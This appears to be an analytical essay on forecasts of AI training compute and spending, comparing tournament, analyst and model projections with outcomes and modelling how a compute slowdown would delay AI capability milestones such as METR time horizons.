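In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov doubted that funding could keep up for long. He compared the systems that trained the leading models of 2022 and 2024 with the data centre planned for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Computing power grew about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55 times a year. The cost of a training system rose from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, or 2.35 times a year.

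At that pace, a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov called the first figure "borderline plausible" but thought developers probably couldn't raise the second without a commercial breakthrough. Without one, compute growth would slow from 3.55 to 1.4 times a year, because only improvements in price-performance would still drive it.

Recent revenue makes the $770 billion system look less impossible than it did when he wrote. The hypothetical data centre described earlier cost $40 billion and rented for $12 billion a year. At the same ratio, the $770 billion system would rent for about $230 billion a year, and a developer that spent half its revenue on it would need to earn $460 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue would reach that level by mid-2030 if it grew from $70 billion by a factor of 1.65 a year, which is much slower than it has been growing.

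But funders would have to commit before that revenue existed. A very large data centre takes two to three years to build, so they would have to decide by about the start of 2028. On the same growth path, OpenAI's revenue would then be about $130 billion a year, and funders would be committing nearly six times that amount. Their decision would depend on how much more growth they expected.

A commenter on the essay argued that Nesov overstated the slowdown. Even with weaker investment, the commenter expected chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year and performance per unit of chip area 1.2-fold, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year. Repeating the roughly 2,000-fold growth that Nesov projects for 2022 to 2028 would then take about 17 years instead of 22. The commenter also suggested that slower investment growth would make chip designers' profit margins collapse, causing a one-time drop in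 the price of compute. Nesov replied that removing the margins would cut the cost of a training system by perhaps 60% at most and shorten the time needed by 2.8 years.

Growth could also fall further than Nesov projects, because he assumes that developers keep spending at the peak level. In Wachter and Wachter's scenario without further booms, capex falls by 60%. If the budget for the largest training system fell by the same proportion, price-performance improving by a factor of 1.4 a year would take almost three years to make up for the cut.

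## Surveys, analysts' estimates and how they turned out

Forecasters can also survey people and average their estimates of future spending. This requires no explicit model, and the estimates can draw on evidence that no model includes. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to compare with what companies spent.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts in topics related to existential risk and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They debated in teams and could change their forecasts until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One question was how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

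For 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million, with a 90% interval of $10–70 million, and the experts' median was $60 million. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, calculates from the 2024 and 2050 forecasts that superforecasters expected spending to double every 8.4 years. This puts their median for 2050 at about $300 million:

$35 million × 2^(26/8.4) ≈ $300 million

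Steady growth would put the cost at $57 million in 2030. The actual forecasts for that year may have been higher, because at least one team expected costs to level off or fall after 2030.

Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered the questions that Hadshar used. Five or six of the experts specialised in AI.

The 2024 forecast was probably already too low when the tournament closed. Hadshar cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in August 2022. On the cost trend that Cottier and colleagues measured, the largest run would have cost about $170 million by the end of 2024, five times the superforecasters' median.

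The superforecasters' 2050 forecast was even less accurate. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's database, the most expensive known training run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. If GPT-4 cost $40 million, as Cottier and colleagues estimate, the record is about $400 million, and developers passed the superforecasters' 2050 median 24 years early. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July–September 2026. That is more than $300 million every three days, though it covered much more than one run.

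The superforecasters' median forecasts for the price of computing power imply that a dollar would buy 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024 and that the price would halve every 4.1 years. Combined with their spending forecasts, this implies that the largest training run would use 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, about as much as GPT-4's, and 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2050. The 1.5 million H100e at Colossus 2 could complete the 2050 run in less than a year.

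### What the forecasts do to AI timelines

Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts into the Direct Approach model in place of Epoch AI's default inputs.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Growth in spending per year | 34–91% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude per year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
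| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

The superforecasters' inputs delayed the median by 29 years, and the experts' inputs delayed it by 16. Slower growth in spending had the largest effect, closely followed by slower algorithmic progress, so compute explains only part of the delay. The starting cost had little effect.

The tournament's growth ranges are too narrow because they pair low forecasts for 2024 with low forecasts for 2050, and high forecasts with high ones. A forecaster who predicted the median of $35 million for 2024 and the top of the 2050 interval, about $1 billion, would expect growth of 14% a year. That is still less than half the bottom of Epoch AI's range at the time, and Epoch AI has since raised its range to 146–246%.

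Cotra's model gives a similar result. With a $35 million starting run, an 8.4-year doubling time and the superforecasters' other inputs, the median date moves from 2050 to about 2090, and the chance that someone can afford the necessary compute by 2050 falls from 46% to 20%. Spending growth is again the largest cause of the change.

The forecasters expected transformative AI even later than these models suggest. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070, and the median expert 16%. With their inputs, the Direct Approach model gives 53% and 65%, so the forecasters would probably reject its estimate of how much compute transformative AI requires. Their doubts about AI may also have lowered their spending forecasts, since companies won't pay billions for a system that earns little. If so, using those forecasts to argue that transformative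 AI will arrive late counts the same doubt twice.

### Why the tournament's forecasts were low

Most of the low forecasts started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Several participants thought training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years. That figure was out of date, but it explains only part of the error. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude (about 3.1-fold) a year from 2009 to July 2022. At that rate, a cost of $10 million in October 2022 would have grown to nearly $120 million by the end of 2024. At 34–91% a year, Epoch AI's old range for the very largest runs, it would have reached only $19–41 million.

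The $35 million median for 2024 was therefore consistent with one of the two past growth trends, but the 2050 median implies growth of less than 9% a year, far below both.

One team cited AI Impacts' 2018 warning that the growth OpenAI had measured, a doubling every 3.4 months, could not last. The team calculated that if it continued, the largest experiment would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company's total budget. The team was right to reject that trend, which had already broken, but its failure is no reason to expect a doubling time of eight years. Sevilla and colleagues had already published slower trends, in which compute doubled every six to ten months.

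Participants also mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google and a shortage of training data. One team predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, although OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-4 by then. The downturn in technology shares also influenced Cotra, who in 2022 lowered her estimate of the chance of a $1 billion training run by 2025. The participants who forecast high spending expected AI to earn more money and rich companies to compete for it, which is largely what happened in the following years.

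The tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, has since scored the 38 questions (out of 172) that have known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress, and experts in the field 24.6%. Participants overestimated climate technology, with the superforecasters' median for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 at 32 times the actual amount. Their errors on AI therefore don't seem to come from a general habit of underestimating new technology.

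Individual forecasters also failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate, but still not clearly better than the algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favour simple rules. Extending the trend would also have beaten the tournament's median forecasts of AI spending, even though that spending changes quickly.

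### Wall Street's estimates

Stock analysts estimate each company's capex several years ahead, and investors follow the average, known as the consensus. In August 2026, Mint (2026) published a Barron's analysis of how far the consensus for fiscal 2027 had moved since the first estimates.

| Company | Rise in the fiscal 2027 estimate |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 266% |
| Oracle | 262% |
| Meta | 162% |
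| Amazon | 147% |
| Microsoft | 78% |
| Average | 183% |
| Average revision over the past decade | 33% |

Analysts now expected on average 2.8 times as much spending as in their first estimates. For Alphabet, the consensus had risen from $82 billion to $301 billion. A Taiwanese news site presented a figure of more than $300 billion as Alphabet's own forecast, but it probably came from this consensus.

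Part of the increase reflects higher prices. Microsoft's April guidance implied that it would pay 15% more for the same purchases. If that were true of all five companies, the average rise without the price increase would be about 146%. The companies' fiscal years also differ. Half of Microsoft's fiscal 2027 falls in calendar 2026, so analysts already knew more about it than about Alphabet's 2027.

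These percentages measure how much analysts revised their estimates. Their errors will be known only when the companies report their results, and the estimates could still fall before then. But the average revision over the past decade was also upward, so analysts' initial estimates had been too low even before the AI boom.

Company guidance was too low as well. In April 2025, AI 2027's compute forecast listed planned capex for 2025 of $75 billion at Alphabet, $100 billion at Amazon and $65 billion at Meta, a total of $240 billion. The three companies spent $292 billion, 22% more than planned.

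### Model projections against results

The table compares projections from earlier sections with the closest available results. AI 2027's figures are those of Romeo Dean's compute forecast.

| Projection | Made in | Projected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: cost of the largest run, 2025 | 2020 | $1 billion | hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026 |
| Cotra: size of the largest run, 2025 | 2020 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
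| Superforecasters: cost of the largest run, 2024 | 2022 | $35 million | about $170 million, from the cost trend |
| Dean: world compute stock, end of 2025 | 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Dean: leading developer's compute, around the end of 2025 | 2025 | 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| Dean: power for AI data centres, end of 2025 | 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW of capacity |
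| Dean: AI data-centre spending, 2025 | 2025 | $400 billion | $410 billion of total capex at four hyperscalers |
| Dean: AI data-centre spending, 2026 | 2025 | $600 billion | $720–740 billion of total capex planned by the same four |

Cotra's forecast for the size of the largest run was close because she overestimated what developers would spend and underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy, and the two errors offset each other. If Grok 4 cost about $400 million, each dollar bought 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, three times her assumption. In 2022 she raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, because newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to use half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. At that price, her original $1 billion budget would have bought a run almost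 eight times the size of Grok 4's.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with more or less predicting the data-centre boom and says she came close on both willingness to spend and price. This praise is fair for the amount of compute, but less so for the cost of known training runs. However, her forecast included unpublished runs, and one of those may have cost $1 billion.

Dean made his forecast only eight months before the end of 2025, so its accuracy on the compute stock is weak evidence about longer forecasts. How accurate it was also depends on whether his "available" chips include those waiting for installation. His power figure may have been low because he assumed 750 watts for each H100e added in 2025. At OpenAI's average of 920 H100e per megawatt, or about 1,090 watts each, 20 million H100e would need about 22 GW. The rest of the gap could be capacity that didn't yet have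 chips.

The spending figures are the hardest to compare. Dean counted AI spending by every company, while the hyperscalers' totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud servers but leave out Oracle, CoreWeave and Chinese companies. Because of these differences, his 2025 projection could be substantially too high or too low without the comparison showing it. His 2026 projection is almost certainly too low, since it would be right only if AI made up about 82% of the four companies' capex and no other company spent anything on AI. Epoch AI expected the annual rate of AI capex alone to approach $1 trillion during 2026.

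### What the errors show

Most of these spending forecasts were too low, but they all cover the same boom. The errors of the superforecasters and the analysts following five companies therefore amount to far fewer independent tests than there are forecasts.

Extrapolation has also produced forecasts that were far too high. Within two years, OpenAI's 2018 trend overstated GPT-3's compute by a factor of more than 500. Capex growth also stalled in 2023, before the boom began. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion in 2022, and the first four spent $150 billion in 2023.

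Past forecast errors justify a wider range in both directions, and some upward shift for the next year or two, for which companies have already placed many of their orders. Raising every new estimate by a third, the average revision of the past decade, would improve forecasts if spending kept growing but worsen them if it fell. In Wachter and Wachter's scenario without another boom, yearly capex drops from $1,090 billion in 2027 to $441 billion. A forecast that spending would stay at the 2027 level would then be 2.5 times the actual figure, and adding a third would make it 3.3 times.

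### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Analysts expected major data-centre operators to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Mint. They put the five hyperscalers' 2026 spending at $799 billion, with $330 billion in the first half and an estimated $469 billion in the second. If both totals cover the same companies, $1 trillion would mean growth of only 25%, after growth of about 78% at the four largest in 2026. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, the compute added in 2027 would then be 1.9 times the amount added in 2026, or 2.7 times if spending kept growing at the 2026 rate.

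Spending would not have to accelerate much further to reach the $1 trillion estimate. If Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta kept spending at their July–September rate throughout 2027, they would spend $835 billion that year. Goldman Sachs' strategists called the consensus "likely too conservative", and the technology analyst Beth Kindig thought projections for 2027 were still too low.

Forecasts of the chip stock also differ. Dean expected 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, but the total will be about 140 million if sales continue to grow 2.5-fold a year from their 2025 level. Epoch AI reports outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026.

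Few people have publicly forecast what training runs will cost in 2030. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following years* (2023) drew only 25 forecasters. Their median for the first year to resolve was $128 million, with the middle half of the distribution between $60 million and $214 million, and the answer was $178 million. For the last year, apparently 2030, the median was $1 billion, the top of the scale, so it doesn't show how much more the forecasters expected. Using the hardware in Epoch AI's conservative scenario for 2030 would cost about $5 billion, which is more than the scale allowed.

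Extrapolations from past spending are much higher. Fortune (2024) reported a median projection by Epoch AI of $140 billion by 2030, which Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, called "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". The $140 billion seems to be the purchase price of the hardware, since Cottier and colleagues' trend for the cost of a training run reaches only about $33 billion by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's median scenario from 2025 involves $200 billion of hardware, and in *AI in 2030* the organization expects the largest models to need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

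The depreciation method puts the cost of using $140–200 billion of hardware for half a year in 2030 at roughly $22–32 billion. The superforecasters' steady path gives $57 million for the same year, about 400 to 560 times lower. Developers have already passed the lower figure, so it no longer works as a forecast. The larger figures depend on investors continuing to pay for growth that most of them have not yet committed to.

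## What a compute slowdown would do to capability forecasts

If investors stop paying for rapid growth in compute, AI systems will probably improve more slowly. In a short model by Whitfill and colleagues, time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

### From compute to time horizons

The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is the multiplier for better algorithms. In the first equation, the horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C. In the second, more experiments make algorithms improve faster (λ), but each improvement makes the next one harder to find (β). Algorithms can therefore keep improving at a steady rate only if experiment compute keeps growing. In the long run, with all growth rates in natural logs:

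growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training and experiments grow at the same rate, the growth of the horizon is:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is roughly the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, this requires a constant γ, which makes the horizon's growth rate a fixed multiple of compute's growth rate.

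In OpenAI's data the multiple is close to 1. If compute and the horizon both grow 3.6-fold a year, halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute slows both to 1.9-fold a year. The horizon then doubles about every 13 months instead of every six and a half, and over five years it grows 25-fold instead of 600-fold.

Algorithmic progress would slow down after compute growth does, but Whitfill and colleagues ignore this lag because they estimate that most of the adjustment takes only months.

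They also tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on researchers as well as experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

L is the number of researchers. The estimate for OpenAI uses an α of 0.67, a λ/β of 0.95, and staff growth of 1.6 times a year. If compute growth halves and hiring continues at that pace, the estimated fall in horizon growth is about 45% instead of 50%. (With compute initially growing 3.5 times a year, the same equation gives about 42%.) If hiring slows along with compute, which is plausible because the same investors pay for both, the fall is again 50%.

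### A test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant with two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size and training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. If γ is constant, a graph of log horizon against log compute should show a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

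They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. This gave 30 data points. After allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss, which raised R² to 0.949.

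The estimated slope is about 0.454. With algorithms held fixed, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute.

This evidence is limited, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from two model families, and results for one model on several benchmarks are not independent. The test also covers only the first equation, so it can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, which is the more disputed part of the model.

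A rough check of both equations together is more encouraging, since multiplying 0.454 by (1 + 0.95) gives 0.89, not far from the multiple of about 1 in OpenAI's data. The model also implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, which is close to an earlier estimate, but the 95% interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold.

### Why harder milestones slip more

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the result to OpenAI's 2025 spending plan, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. They projected that AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend.

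A slowdown delays only the growth that is still needed when it begins:

delay = years still needed at the old rate × (old growth rate / new growth rate − 1)

The table shows the delays if growth slows at the start of 2028.

| Date on the old trend | Delay if the growth rate halves | Delay if it falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 0.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Mid-2029 | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
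| Mid-2030 | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |

An AI system's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it takes longer to reach one month, and more of the growth it needs falls in the slow period. The delays in the last column are close to those that Whitfill and colleagues found. In that column, compute grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year after 2028, roughly what better chips would provide if spending stayed flat.

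Diminishing returns to compute lengthen the delays, while increasing returns would shorten them. If each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last, later milestones need more growth after the slowdown. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. The fit to the Llama and Qwen data also improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972.

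OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, which suggests shorter delays. In the earlier example, raising the total from $600 billion to $856 billion increased spending in 2030 by 63%. If compute also rose 63% and then grew 1.4 times a year, milestones after 2030 would come about a year and a half sooner. If rents stayed 30% higher, they would come only about eight months sooner. Growth after 2030 could still be just as slow if OpenAI spends the extra money early.

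### Horizons have grown faster since 2024

Recent time horizons do not fit strict proportionality well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found faster growth in recent years.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

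If the multiple stayed near 1, compute would have had to grow about 17-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold over two years, or 4.1-fold a year. Its research compute probably grew more slowly. Figures from Epoch AI suggest that the share used for research and training fell from about 71% in 2024 to 50% in 2025. If so, research compute grew about 3.2-fold in 2025, while total compute grew 4.5-fold.

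Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in METR's update, fits somewhat better. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that its compute spending grows 4-fold a year. With chip performance per dollar improving 1.49-fold a year, its compute would grow about 6-fold a year. This is close to the growth in horizons since 2023 but far below the growth since 2024. The spending also includes compute for serving customers.

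Measurement error could explain part of the gap. METR warns that the trend depends on which tasks are included, and it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 57% and 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the trend. METR gives no interval for growth since 2024, but its 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. Even at 161 days, horizons would grow by a factor of 4.8 a year, faster than OpenAI's compute.

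METR corrected another error in March 2026, but the longer trends barely changed. Poleg charts a later set of 26 models up to April 2026, with doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

The essay *METR Time Horizons* suggests that the speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small part of training compute. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year while the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 2% to 50% over two years, compute for reinforcement learning grows 20-fold a year. Once the share stops rising, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as total training compute. The essay therefore forecasts that horizon growth will return to its old pace in 2026 or 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives the same explanation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, although he thinks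 a lasting acceleration is also plausible.

The 80% horizon offers some support for a temporary boost. A commenter on the essay observed that this horizon rose quickly until OpenAI's o3 and then seemed to return to its earlier slope. But that reading is based on a handful of models, and newer ones are harder to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. As of September 2026, METR had added no models since May.

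Even a temporary speed-up can change the forecast a lot. By the essay's calculation, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would make horizons about ten times longer. A tenfold increase equals 1.8 years of growth at 3.6 times a year. In the table above, a milestone due in mid-2029 slips to the start of 2034 if growth slows to a quarter of its earlier rate. With a tenfold head start, AI systems would reach that milestone in late 2027, before the slowdown begins.

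The actual starting point has moved less than this, but enough to matter. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes in late 2025. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is five doublings longer. AI systems would reach that horizon in mid-2028 at one doubling every 196 days, and in early 2027 at one every 89 days. Much of the four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues found for this milestone could therefore disappear, even if compute slows in 2028 as they assumed. There would still be long delays in reaching longer horizons and higher reliability.

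### Can AI researchers make up for less compute?

AI systems could also speed up AI research. In the extreme case, a software-only singularity, they would improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen and say their model would stop applying if it began.

In their version with research labour, if the growth rate of compute halved, from 3.5 to 1.9 times a year, research labour would have to grow almost sixfold a year instead of 1.6-fold to keep the horizon growing at its old rate. Hiring people could not achieve this, but AI agents might. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. But usage doesn't measure how much research the agents get done.

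The main reply is that AI agents doing research would still need compute for experiments to test their ideas. The labour equation may understate this problem because it lets extra labour replace experiments without limit. Running the agents also takes compute.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a modified AI Futures Model to compare a company that holds its research compute constant with one that first cuts it to a tenth. The second company takes about six times as long to get from one capability milestone to the next (80% interval 3.5 to 8). At first it progresses at a tenth of the speed because it has only a tenth of the compute for training, but it regains some speed as its algorithms improve. If the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding, the company takes about five times as long.

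Compute therefore matters a lot in this model even when AI does the research. But the estimate depends on how strongly software progress responds to experiment compute, and the modellers based their figure for this on a poll of AI researchers. The comparison is also between two companies that each have a fixed amount of compute and keep advancing, whereas in Whitfill and colleagues' basic model, progress at constant compute slows towards zero.

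In most simulations of the AI Futures Model, most of the progress towards AI that can do almost everything people can comes from software. This doesn't by itself contradict Whitfill and colleagues, since much of that software progress comes from experiments. The models differ on what happens once AI becomes good at research. In the AI Futures Model, AI systems also improve at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, so each experiment yields more.

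In 38% of the simulations, better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last, with no extra compute. With median settings, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before, so compute growth would still matter. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, adds that companies with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments. The model doesn't account for this shift.

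The modellers also now expect a smaller effect from automating AI research before coding is fully automated, which moved their date for superhuman coding about two years later than in their earlier model. Counting experiment compute as an input moved it about another year.

### Slowing from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow for a related reason. In February 2026, he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Developers could still raise compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched that for initial training, and he thought they could afford another tenfold increase. He also expected them to spend more compute on each answer, which can lengthen measured horizons but makes each task more expensive. Once developers have used up these gains, he thinks scaling might contribute half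 as much to progress as before.

Ord considers the returns to compute poor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That increase would take ten years if compute grew 4-fold a year, and 41 years if it grew 1.4-fold a year. But a small drop in error can come with a large gain in what a model can do, and time horizons have grown about as fast as compute over the longer record. The error figures are therefore weak evidence for a slowdown in useful capabilities. Ord also worries that reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Many benchmarks consist of such tasks, so they may overstate progress on other kinds of task.

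*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that effective compute would keep growing quickly even if spending stopped rising as a share of GDP. If algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, effective compute grows tenfold every 1.6 years. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate even when experiment compute grows more slowly. In Whitfill and colleagues' basic model, with λ/β at 0.95, algorithms would eventually improve only about 1.4-fold a year, and a tenfold gain in effective compute would take 3.5 years. Past data can't show which figure is closer, because both estimates come from years when experiment compute was growing quickly.
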